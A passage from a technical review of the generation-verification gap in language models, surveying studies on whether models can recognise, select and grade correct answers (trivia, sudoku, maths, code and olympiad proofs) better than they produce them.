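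Davidson and colleagues reply that the models had probably seen these facts often enough to reach the third regime, where the gap closes. This can explain only part of the result. Even the largest Qwen-2 model got most of its answers wrong, so many of the facts can't have been in the third regime. They could have been in the first, where a model can't recognise the answer either, but the experiment can't show this.

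The two studies also measure different things. Suppose a model always gives the right answer to 40 questions and always gives the same wrong answer to each of 60 others. Even a perfect verifier would gain nothing by selecting among its answers, because the 128 answers to each question would be either all right or all wrong. A model can therefore be excellent at recognising right answers and still gain nothing from selection. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer themselves, so their models could recognise answers they would never have produced.

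In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book or who makes a certain vehicle, and drew 1,000 answers to each. They picked the best answer with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal state whether an answer is right.

The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy to only 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to the list wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

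One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 had a 76% chance of answering "BMW". It never wrote "Volvo Buses", but the probe ranked that answer first. When asked directly whether each answer was correct, the model rated both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" 98% likely to be right. A trained probe can therefore find information that the model's own verdict doesn't reflect, so the 32.0% may overstate what the model would achieve by judging answers in words.

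The probe also fell far short of a perfect selector, which would have reached 44.3% using only the models' own answers. Selection on factual questions therefore fails sometimes because none of the models' answers is right and sometimes because the selector misses a right one. Song and colleagues' result is good evidence that a model gains little by checking its own trivia answers, but it doesn't show how well the model would check answers from another source.

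### A weaker grip or different knowledge?

Davidson and colleagues attribute part of the gap to verdicts being yes-or-no answers, whereas a name can take several tokens and is wrong if any one of them is wrong. If a model has a 70% chance of getting each of a name's four tokens right, it will get the whole name right only 24% of the time.

This can't be the whole explanation, because models sometimes fail to recall names that they can easily write in another context. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the original passage, cut off just before a name, and checked whether it could supply the name. The strongest models, including GPT-5, could do so for 95 to 98% of the facts. When asked about the same facts without the passage, GPT-5 reliably answered only 83% of the questions.

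Recall was even harder when the question reversed the order of the source text. GPT-5 reliably answered only 74% of reversed questions, such as "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" when the text names the band before the club. But when the models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than the others. The models had apparently stored the link between the band and the club, but had more trouble recalling the band when given the club.

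When Calderon and colleagues let models reason before answering, those trained to reason recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and no more than 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning setting from low to medium had almost no effect on recall. Both results could hold if most of the benefit comes from the first few steps of reasoning, or if reasoning helps more with recalling names than with recalling scores and index levels.

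Recognition therefore seems to need a weaker hold on the same knowledge than recall does. On this view, a question is linked to many possible answers. Recall produces the answer with the strongest link, while recognition accepts any answer whose link is strong enough. This would explain all three phases of the invented-facts experiment. During learning, the link to Hoibalbali becomes strong enough for recognition before it becomes the strongest. During later training, it stops being the strongest before it becomes too weak for recognition. After an update, the new answer has the strongest link, but the link to the old one is still strong enough for recognition.

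In people, however, recognition isn't always easier than recall. Tulving (1968), in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, had 16 people learn 48 pairs of words until they had recalled every pair correctly twice. When they saw the second words on their own, they failed to recognise about 10% of them. Tulving explained this by arguing that the first word of a pair was a better cue for the memory than the second word itself. Cues may matter for models too. A recognition question about Hoibalbali mentions both the drug and the disease, while the recall question mentions only the disease.

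Psychologists have also long disagreed about what recognition consists of. As *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory* explains, some think it draws on two processes, recollection of the original event and a bare sense of familiarity, while others think there is only one memory signal, which varies in strength. *Revisiting the remember–know task* reports a failed attempt to replicate an important finding in favor of two processes. Other evidence for two processes remains, but it is also disputed.

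A model may say "yes" to a claim only because the claim resembles something in its training text. Orhan's models could tell old sentences from new ones after a single exposure, but the task did not test whether the sentences were true. Familiarity would also explain why Davidson and colleagues' models went on accepting outdated answers. One way to test this would be to train a model on sentences that deny a claim, such as "Hoibalbali does not cure Blue Striped Axzazari", and then ask whether the claim is true. A model that relied on familiarity would tend to say yes.

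The evidence so far is better explained by a single stored association than by separate bodies of knowledge for recall and recognition. But an overseer needs to know whether a claim is still true, and a stored association between a drug and a disease doesn't include that information. Rejecting a wrong answer is even weaker evidence of knowledge because, as Gekhman and colleagues point out, a model can have enough information to rule out an answer without having enough to identify the right one. Before relying on a model to check facts, an overseer should test it on answers that used to be right but no longer are.

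## Models that pick out their own best answers

When nobody else can judge an answer, a developer can have a model answer the same question many times and keep the answers the model itself rates highest. Song and colleagues used this method in their trivia experiment and found almost no benefit. The experiment was part of a larger study that formally defined the generation-verification gap and also measured it on mathematics and sudoku.

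### What selection adds

In this definition, a generator $f$ answers a question $x$ with an answer $y$. The utility $u(x,y)$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the average utility, $J(f)$, is just the generator's accuracy. A verifier $g$, which may be the same model, gives each answer a score $\hat u_g(x,y)$, and a function $w$ turns the score into a weight. In the simplest case, answers that reach a threshold get a weight of 1 and the rest get 0, which amounts to throwing the rest away. Multiplying each answer's probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1 again, gives a reweighted generator, $f[w(\hat u_g)]$. The gap is the accuracy this adds:

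$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big)-J(f).$$

A gain of one point means more to a generator that is already 98% accurate than to one at 40%, because it removes half of the remaining errors. The relative gap takes this into account. If $a(x)$ is the accuracy on question $x$ before selection and $a'(x)$ the accuracy afterwards, then

$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{rel}}(f,g)=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{a'(x)-a(x)}{1-a(x)}\right],$$

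where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all questions. This is roughly the share of errors that selection removes.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and 40 of them are right. The verifier accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 32 right answers and 24 wrong ones. Of these 56 answers, 57.1% are right, up from 40%, so the gap is 17.1 points. The relative gap is this gap divided by the 60% of original answers that were wrong, or 28.6%.

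Now suppose only 1% of the answers are right. Out of 1,000 answers, the same verifier keeps 8 of the 10 right ones and 396 of the 990 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 1% to about 2%, a gap of about one point. If none of the answers is right, everything the verifier keeps is wrong and the gap is zero. A better verifier wouldn't help, since even a perfect one could only reject every answer.

In all three cases, the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, a balanced accuracy of 70%. Selection multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio of these two rates, 80/40 = 2. Odds of 40 to 60 become 80 to 60, and odds of 1 to 99 become 2 to 99, but odds of zero stay at zero.

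*LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) defines selection as choosing among candidates that the generator has already written. Song and colleagues' measure has the same limit, so it can't show whether a model can judge answers it never produces. The experiments with invented facts avoided this problem by supplying the right answers.

### Larger models removed more of their errors

Song and colleagues tested seven families of models, all now at least two years old. They used base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained further to follow instructions, because that further training can already include learning from self-selected answers. As in the trivia experiment, each model wrote 128 answers to every question, but here it judged them in three ways. The multiple-choice method, also used for trivia, scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the word "Correct".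 In the chain-of-thought method, the model wrote a short justification before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. In the tournament method, it compared answers two at a time, and the winners went on to the next round.

The Qwen-1.5 family got these results on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, using scores from 1 to 10:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
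|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

Selection added about two points at every model size from 4 billion parameters up. The larger models had fewer errors left, so the same two points removed a larger share of their errors. Song and colleagues suggest that the relative gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in training. But the pattern depends on the method. The 14-billion-parameter model lost 5.6 points with multiple choice at one common setting. Chat versions of the Qwen models didn't follow the trend either.

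The smallest Qwen-1.5 model gained less than half a point from any method, but Song and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that small models cannot improve themselves this way. The half-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained 3 to 5 points in three of the four multiple-choice settings, although it lost 6.6 points in the other.

Song and colleagues also let models judge each other's answers. For any given generator, a larger verifier produced a larger gap. For any given verifier, the gap shrank as the generator grew, which matters when a weak model has to oversee a stronger one. They suggest the gap shrank because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to detect. But a stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, which leaves less room for improvement, and the absolute gap doesn't separate the two effects.

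### Why small models couldn't check a sudoku

Sudoku should be ideal for this method because a solution is much easier to check than to find. Song and colleagues gave the models 288 four-by-four puzzles, each with a single solution, and had them reason in words when solving and when checking.

| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy of all grids | Gain from selection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.7% | −0.1 |
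| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Selection nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy, to 25.8%. In the other families too, only the largest models made clear gains. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model went from 1.7% to 7.2%, but the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models of the same size did slightly worse after selection.

The small models rarely wrote a right grid, so even a decent verifier would have had few right grids to find, but this only partly explains their results. If all the puzzles were equally hard, a verifier that accepted right grids twice as often as wrong ones would have raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 2.1% to about 4.1%. The model gained nothing, so its verdicts must have been nearly useless. On the same assumption, the 72-billion-parameter model accepted right grids about 3.6 times as often as wrong ones, which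 is useful but far from perfect.

Complexity theory counts the steps in a check and assumes the checker performs each one correctly, but a language model can get any of them wrong. It reads the grid as a line of text, so it has to collect each column from four separate places, and it has to keep track of whether an earlier row failed. If a model judges each of the twelve rows, columns and boxes correctly 95% of the time, and rejects the grid when any one of them seems wrong, it will accept a correct grid only 54% of the time.

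The instructions listed the rules and included a complete worked check, so the problem wasn't that the models didn't know the rules. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen plenty of marked mathematics in training but hardly any checked sudokus. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Whatever the cause, the result shows that a model can lack the skill to carry out a check, even when the check needs no insight into how to solve the puzzle.

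Newer models are much better at solving puzzles. According to *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language* (2025), open models solved 0.04% of a set of six-by-six sudokus, while o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, solved 59% of a sample of 100. The leading models can now also solve many nine-by-nine puzzles, which are much harder. The question for these models is how much they still gain by checking their own work.

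### Training on the selected answers

If selection improves a model's answers, a developer can train the model on the selected ones so that it gives similar answers on the first attempt, then repeat the process. Song and colleagues did this with four Qwen-1.5 models on school mathematics. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in the 72-billion-parameter model as in the 7-billion one. On harder problems, it took four rounds.

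In the first round, the two smaller models improved more than selection could explain, because training had taught them to write their final answer in the format the marking program required. Measured accuracy in self-improvement studies can therefore rise without any change in the underlying answers.

The earlier example helps explain why the gains run out. After the first round, the model has learned to produce answers like the 32 right and 24 wrong ones that it accepted. If it always gives the same verdict on the same answer, it will now accept everything it writes, because training has removed the errors it can detect, and accuracy will stay at 57.1%. If each verdict were instead drawn independently with the same acceptance rates, the second round would raise accuracy to 72.7% and the third to 84.2%. The experiments look much more like the first case.

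The models' answers also became less varied. Pass@k rose over the rounds when k was small and fell when k was large, so a trained model was more likely to be right on its first attempt but solved fewer questions when it had many attempts. This also happened when Song and colleagues had the 72-billion-parameter model select answers for the 7-billion one, but not when they selected answers using the true solutions. So the likely cause is that the verifier accepts some wrong answers, and these crowd out right answers that the model gives only rarely.

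In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) later found a similar limit in methods that skip the explicit check and instead reward a model for being confident or for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Accuracy rose and then fell with every method, and the timing depended mostly on the starting model. Their analysis shows that such training strengthens whatever the model already prefers. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time, majority voting pushes it towards always being right, but if the percentages are reversed, it pushes the model towards always being wrong.

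*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports the same kind of collapse under long training. Only majority voting in models already specialised in mathematics avoided it, presumably because their most common answer was right more often.

Two ways around this look promising. He and colleagues based the reward on actually checking answers, using tasks where checking is easier than solving, and found that training kept improving a model without a collapse, although they call this evidence preliminary. In *Co-RL* (2026), several models trained together, each taking its rewards from another model, and improved on the starting models by 3.0 to 7.9% on average across seven tests. Using models from different families and of different sizes helped because they were less likely to make the same mistakes.

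### Models that already check as they go

The scaling trend in Song and colleagues' study doesn't seem to extend to models trained to reason. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine kinds of task. They measured "verifier gain", the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers (17.1 points in the example). Older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained something from checking their own answers, but the stronger Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gained very little.

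Lu and colleagues think this is because the stronger models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1 to 2% of those from the older families. An answer that has passed one check by a model is less likely to fail a second check by the same model. The phrases are only a rough sign of checking, but their frequency fits the results.

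A model that catches its mistakes before it finishes writing will have a small gap because it verifies its answer while generating it. It may still be a much better verifier than an older model with a large gap. Lu and colleagues' results support this, because the reasoning models gained most when they judged answers from other model families. Models were also more likely to accept wrong answers that resembled their own, so a developer who wants a second opinion has reason to get it from a different kind of model.

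Gains were also larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions that require specialised knowledge, which fits Song and colleagues' result on trivia.

### Errors that more checking doesn't remove

Even the strongest models would benefit from a perfect selector, one that always picks out a successful attempt if there is one. On Terminal-Bench 4, a test of work done through a computer's command line, using such a selector on five attempts instead of making only one would raise the share of tasks solved by 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026) investigated why models can't reliably pick out their own successful attempts.

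The researchers had two open models write 128 answers per question in mathematics, programming and puzzles, then score their own answers repeatedly. Their best method shuffles the answers into groups of four, has the model score each group together, and averages the scores over many shuffles. Seeing answers side by side helps a model to judge them, as *$V_1$* (2026) had also found with pairs. But however many times the models scored their answers, accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and eight attempts at each command-line task, it levelled off about 9 points below pass@8.

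To find out why, Buvanesh and colleagues looked at pairs made up of one wrong answer and one right one. Let $p$ be the probability that the scoring procedure ranks the wrong answer at least as high as the right one. Then

$$p=p^2+p(1-p).$$

They call the first term squared bias and the second variance. If the wrong answer comes out ahead in 30% of single scorings, averaging many scorings will usually push $p$ towards 0, and both terms disappear. If it comes out ahead in 70% of them, averaging will usually push $p$ towards 1. The variance disappears then too, but only because the model now makes the same mistake every time.

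In the experiments, extra scoring steadily reduced the variance, but the bias soon stopped falling. By extrapolating, Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that bias would account for 91 to 99% of the remaining ranking error. This resembles repeated self-training, where the errors that survive are those the model consistently accepts. In a preliminary experiment, bias fell when other models judged the answers, which fits Lu and colleagues' advice to judge with a model from a different family.

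A weak judge can look impressive if researchers compare it with the wrong thing. In *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters answered questions about videos eight times each, and other models selected among its answers:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 answers the questions itself | 32.5% |
| Phi-3.5 selects among the eight answers | 51.8% |
| One answer from the 27-billion-parameter model | 55.6% |
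| Majority vote among the eight answers | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol selects among the eight answers | 62.0% |
| A perfect selector | 78.8% |

Phi-3.5, a small model, was 19.3 points more accurate at selecting answers than at solving problems. Its selection score was high because the answers it chose from were good. Picking one of the eight answers at random would have been more accurate, at 55.6%, and by Song and colleagues' measure the model's gap is −3.8 points. GPT-5.6 Sol did improve on random selection, but only by about a quarter as much as a perfect selector would have, and simple voting achieved half of that gain without a verifier.

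### When a model writes its own tests

Developers can also check programs by running them. They can have a model write tests, such as "given the list 3, 1, 2, the program should return 1, 2, 3", and see which programs pass, rather than ask the model whether a program looks right. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) used this method to find out whether a small model that fits on a personal computer could make up for its size through repeated attempts.

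One experiment used a programming model with 7 billion parameters, compressed by storing each parameter in about 4 bits instead of 16. On MBPP+, a collection of short programming tasks, the model was right 71.6% of the time with one attempt. With 50 attempts and its own tests to choose among them, it reached 78.6%, slightly more than the 77.9% that an uncompressed model with 32 billion parameters got with one attempt. The smaller model used about a tenth as much memory as the larger one.

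This works because compression often makes right answers rarer without eliminating them. When Galanti and colleagues stored each parameter of a 27-billion-parameter model in one bit, its accuracy on a single attempt fell by 2 to 8 points across four sets of tasks. But the share of tasks it solved at least once in 50 attempts changed by no more than 1.5 points.

Selection can fail for three separate reasons, and the study measures each one:

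- **No right program.** None of the candidates works, so there is nothing to select.
- **Uninformative tests.** A right program and a wrong one pass and fail exactly the same tests. For example, if no test list contains a repeated number, a sorting program that deletes duplicates will look just as good as a correct one.
- **A poor choice.** The tests do separate right programs from wrong ones, but the selection rule picks a wrong one anyway. This can happen when some of the tests are themselves mistaken and the rule trusts them.

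To measure the second cause, Galanti and colleagues calculated how well an ideal selector would do if it knew only which tests each program had passed. They drew up to 500 programs per task from the 7-billion-parameter model, with these results:

| Task collection | Right program chosen | Poor choice | Uninformative tests | No right program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
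| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.2% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 57.1% |

Song and colleagues' measure would combine all of these into one number, although they need different remedies. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, more than half of the tasks had no correct program even after 500 attempts, so only a better generator could solve them. On BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve many software libraries, better tests would help almost as much as a better generator. Extra attempts had stopped helping on the two easier collections, where the uncompressed model scored the same with 500 candidates as with 50.

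When a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, wrote the tests for the same programs, accuracy changed by only 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 points on HumanEval+. Galanti and colleagues think the tests still left out the cases where wrong programs fail. Tests written by the benchmark's creators were much more effective. On BigCodeBench, the compressed model's accuracy with 50 attempts was 53.5% when it relied on its own tests and 67.9% when it could use some of theirs.

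## Models that grade mathematics they cannot solve

To test whether a model can recognise a right answer it never writes, researchers can take problems it gets wrong, give it other models' solutions, and see whether it grades them better than chance. Having the model select among its own answers can't show this. Mathematics suits the test because experts can usually agree on which solutions are right, and because a written solution shows its reasoning, which gives a grader more to check than a bare fact does. But most solutions are in ordinary prose, which Lean's kernel can't check.

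### Solving again or reading the steps

A teacher without an answer key can grade homework by solving each problem and comparing answers, or by checking that each line of a student's solution follows from the lines before it.

Take the problem of adding up 1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + … + 1/(99×100), and this solution, which contains an error:

1. Each fraction splits in two: 1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1).
2. The sum is therefore (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + … + (1/99 − 1/100).
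3. Every term in the middle cancels, which leaves 1 − 1/99.
4. The answer is 98/99.

The third line is wrong, because the sum reduces to 1 − 1/100, which is 99/100. A grader solving the problem from scratch would have to think of splitting the fractions, or else add up 99 of them without a slip. Reading the steps requires neither, because the solution already splits the fractions. The grader can test the first line with k = 2, which correctly gives 1/6 = 1/2 − 1/3, and can see that the second line ends in 1/100 with nothing after it to cancel it.

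The accuracy of the first method depends directly on the ability to solve. Say that a grader solves a problem with probability $p$ and accepts a solution only if its answer matches the grader's own. It then accepts a right solution with probability $p$. It rejects a wrong one whenever its own answer is right, and also when both answers are wrong but different. If $m$ is the chance that two wrong answers coincide, then

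$$\text{balanced accuracy}=p+\frac{(1-p)(1-m)}{2}.$$

A grader that re-solves each problem and always gets it wrong scores $(1-m)/2$, which is at most 50%. So a model that grades better than chance on problems it always gets wrong must be doing something other than re-solving them.

Models that grade a solution often solve the problem again themselves, even when nobody tells them to. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents if Bob picks either of the two matching balls among his six, so the probability is 1/3. A small model got this right. GPT-4o, acting as the grader, correctly counted two suitable balls out of six, but then gave the answer as 1/5 and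 rejected the solution. On hard problems, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

The formula also explains why models in the same study graded worse than chance on hard logic questions, some of which had only three possible answers. With three options, two wrong answers match half the time, so a grader that always gets the question wrong and marks answers by comparing them with its own would score only 25%.

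A grader can catch other errors, such as contradictions, by reading carefully, even if it has no idea how to solve the problem. Llama-3.1-8B was asked to find the probability that two numbers, each picked at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. It correctly wrote that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. Qwen2.5-72B rejected this solution.

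### What happens when the grader has the answer

One way to separate grading from solving is to give the grader a correct answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) did this in *No Free Labels*. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an existing test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and experts marked their answers. Five of the models then graded the answers as well, so the researchers could look separately at how each one graded the questions it had got wrong.

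The table shows how well the judges' verdicts on single answers agreed with the experts', measured by Cohen's kappa. Kappa is 0 when two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Judge | Questions it solved, no reference | Questions it failed, no reference | Failed, with its own answer as reference | Failed, with an expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
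| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

On questions they had failed, the judges did only slightly better than chance, and Phi-4's margin is small enough to be noise. Providing an expert's answer greatly improved the judging. GPT-4o could evidently compare two answers well, but it didn't know the right one.

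In a second task, the judges had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o's agreement on questions it had failed was higher than in the single-answer task. With its own answer as a reference, its agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had solved and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had failed. This would be expected if the reference pushed the model towards solving the question and comparing answers, which helps when its own answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. The single-answer results fit this explanation less well, since two judges did better on failed questions when given their own wrong answers.

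Even the small margin over chance may overstate how well these models can grade without solving. A question counted as failed after one wrong attempt, while the judges graded each answer five times and took the majority verdict. A judge could therefore have worked out the right answer while grading, even though its earlier attempt was wrong. The models also date from 2024, and most of the questions test knowledge of finance, where a wrong figure may look no different from a right one.

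### Grading olympiad proofs

Proofs give a grader more to inspect. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. The solutions came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. People with mathematical training spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked a proper justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. By this standard, 1,080 steps, or 58%, were right.

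Claude Sonnet 4 comes closest to the test at the start of this section. Only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct in every step. But when it graded the full set of 200 solutions, it accepted about 98% of the fully correct ones and rejected about 59% of the rest, for a balanced accuracy of 78%. (These two rates are calculated from their ordinary and harmonic means, which Pandit and colleagues report.) A grader that could only solve each problem itself and compare the results would have done far worse on problems this hard for it.

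This is the best evidence here that a model can grade mathematics it can't solve, but Claude may have understood some of the problems it failed, because it had one attempt at each and a single poorly justified step was enough to fail a solution. Its rejections were also imprecise, since the first step it marked wrong was the one where the errors began in only about 24% of the flawed solutions. In many others it reached the right verdict after missing the original mistake or objecting to a different step. That is good enough for throwing out bad proofs but of limited use for repairing them.

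Pandit and colleagues also had the three models grade their own solutions. For nearly every problem, a model marked a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. They take this as a hopeful sign that graders need not be as strong as the models they grade. However, the comparison gives the grader a head start. If six of a solution's ten steps are right, a grader that ticks all ten will agree with the human markers on six of them, which is exactly the share the solver got right. In general, if $c$ of $n$ steps are right and the grader catches $E$ of the wrong steps but wrongly flags $F$ of the right ones, then

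$$\text{share graded correctly}-\text{share solved correctly}=\frac{c-F+E}{n}-\frac{c}{n}=\frac{E-F}{n}.$$

The result therefore shows only that the models caught errors more often than they raised false alarms, so a model that caught just one error in ten would pass if it never raised a false alarm.

The same arithmetic applies to the whole collection, where ticking every step would score 58%:

| Grader | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | All steps graded correctly |
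|---|---|---|---|
| Ticking every step | 100% | 0% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% | 84% |

Llama's 61% is only three points above the 58% that a grader could score without reading anything. Most of the weaker graders among the 29 that Pandit and colleagues tested failed in this way, by approving nearly everything. Models that were better at solving hard problems also tended to be better graders, so Pandit and colleagues suggest that grading may require some minimum solving ability. This is compatible with their more hopeful conclusion, since a grader could need some of that ability but less than the solver needs.

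Two of the missed errors suggest why skill would help a grader. In one solution, Gemini proved a claim at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. In another, Claude split its argument into cases and dealt with only one of them. The grader, an open model called Seed-OSS-36B, approved both steps. Unlike the mistake in the sum of fractions, which was visible in the text, these errors were omissions. Each line of an incomplete argument may be true, so a grader has to notice what is missing, which is much easier for someone who knows how a complete proof would go.

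gpt-oss-120B graded better when it reasoned for longer. The harmonic mean of its two rates on steps rose from 61% at its lowest reasoning setting to 75% at its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick gradings by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. This fits the earlier finding that repeated scoring removes random errors but leaves the ones a model makes every time.

### Why the link is strongest on medium problems

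Zhou and colleagues examined the link between solving and grading more systematically. They had 15 models write 64 answers to each of 4,444 problems, just over half in mathematics and the rest in logic and general knowledge. They measured a problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it. Each model then graded a sample of all the models' answers, half of them correct where possible.

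Over all the problems together, better solvers were better graders. Sorting the problems by difficulty gives a more complicated picture:

- **Hard problems.** Where 20 to 30% of attempts at a mathematics problem succeeded, Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% and Qwen3-32B about 60%, but both had a balanced accuracy of roughly 70% as graders.
- **Medium problems.** Where 40 to 50% succeeded, grading improved steadily with solving, and the correlation was above 0.9. Qwen3-32B solved about 80% and graded at 75%, while a model that solved about 50% graded at 70%.
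- **Easy problems.** Where over 90% succeeded, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, yet their grading accuracy differed by about 10 points.

Part of the explanation is statistical. On the easiest problems, almost every model has a solving score close to 100%, so this score can't explain why some grade better than others. The models still differ in their ability to see a subtle flaw in someone else's argument, which a model can lack even when it can solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues think that on hard problems, even the best of these models is below the level at which solving skill begins to improve grading. Medium problems are the only ones where the models range from poor to good at solving and the good ones are skilled enough for it to improve their grading.

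Although the correlation was 0.9, solving 30 percentage points more of the medium problems went with only about five points of extra grading accuracy. The correlation doesn't show that the models graded by solving, either. By the formula above, a grader that solves 80% of problems and compares answers would have a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, even if its wrong answers always matched the wrong answers it was grading. Qwen3-32B's was 75%, so it would probably have graded better by working out its own answer without reading the solution, then checking whether the final answers matched.

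One likely reason is that models do less work when grading. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, GPT-4o wrote an average of 193 tokens to grade an answer and 482 to solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem before grading and, in a separate test, to check each solution step by step. Under both instructions, right answers were still easier for the model to recognise on easier problems. The comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two methods, because a model told to check steps can still work out the answer itself.

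How often a model caught wrong answers also depended on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models' wrong answers more often contained arithmetic slips or contradictions, while stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, which leaves a reader fewer signs of the error.

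### Better graders that add less

A more accurate grader isn't always more useful. Lu and colleagues had models grade their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. In all three cases, the models that solved more problems also graded more accurately. But the better solvers gained no more than the worse ones from grading their own answers.

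A model can grade its answers accurately and still gain little from selecting among them. The model in the earlier selection example, which was right 40% of the time and gained 17 points, graded 68% of its answers correctly. Suppose a second model is right 90% of the time and accepts every answer except a tenth of its wrong ones. It grades 91% of its answers correctly but gains less than one point. Its grading accuracy is high mostly because the answers it accepts were already likely to be right.

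Better solvers were also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or a model in the same family. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. Training models to reason strengthened this pattern. It raised the solving accuracy of the Qwen3 models by 35.4% on average, but they also accepted more of their own mistakes.

### When the answer key is wrong

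The large improvement in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment came from expert answers, so someone had to be able to solve the problems correctly. The team borrowed 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, 15 of which came with GPT-4 reference answers that were wrong or badly reasoned. When the researchers deliberately gave judges wrong references, agreement with the experts fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 without a reference. GPT-4o could answer these questions, so some of the judges were probably better off relying on their own answers. Occasionally a judge identified a reference as wrong and overruled it. References that GPT-4o wrote and people checked worked nearly as well as human ones (0.61 against 0.69), which suggests that experts can save time by checking answers instead of writing them.

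Experts' answer keys can be wrong too, which becomes a serious problem once models are as good as the experts. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists. Each problem would typically take a world expert about a day or less to solve. A program compared the models' final answers with the contributors'. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 right.

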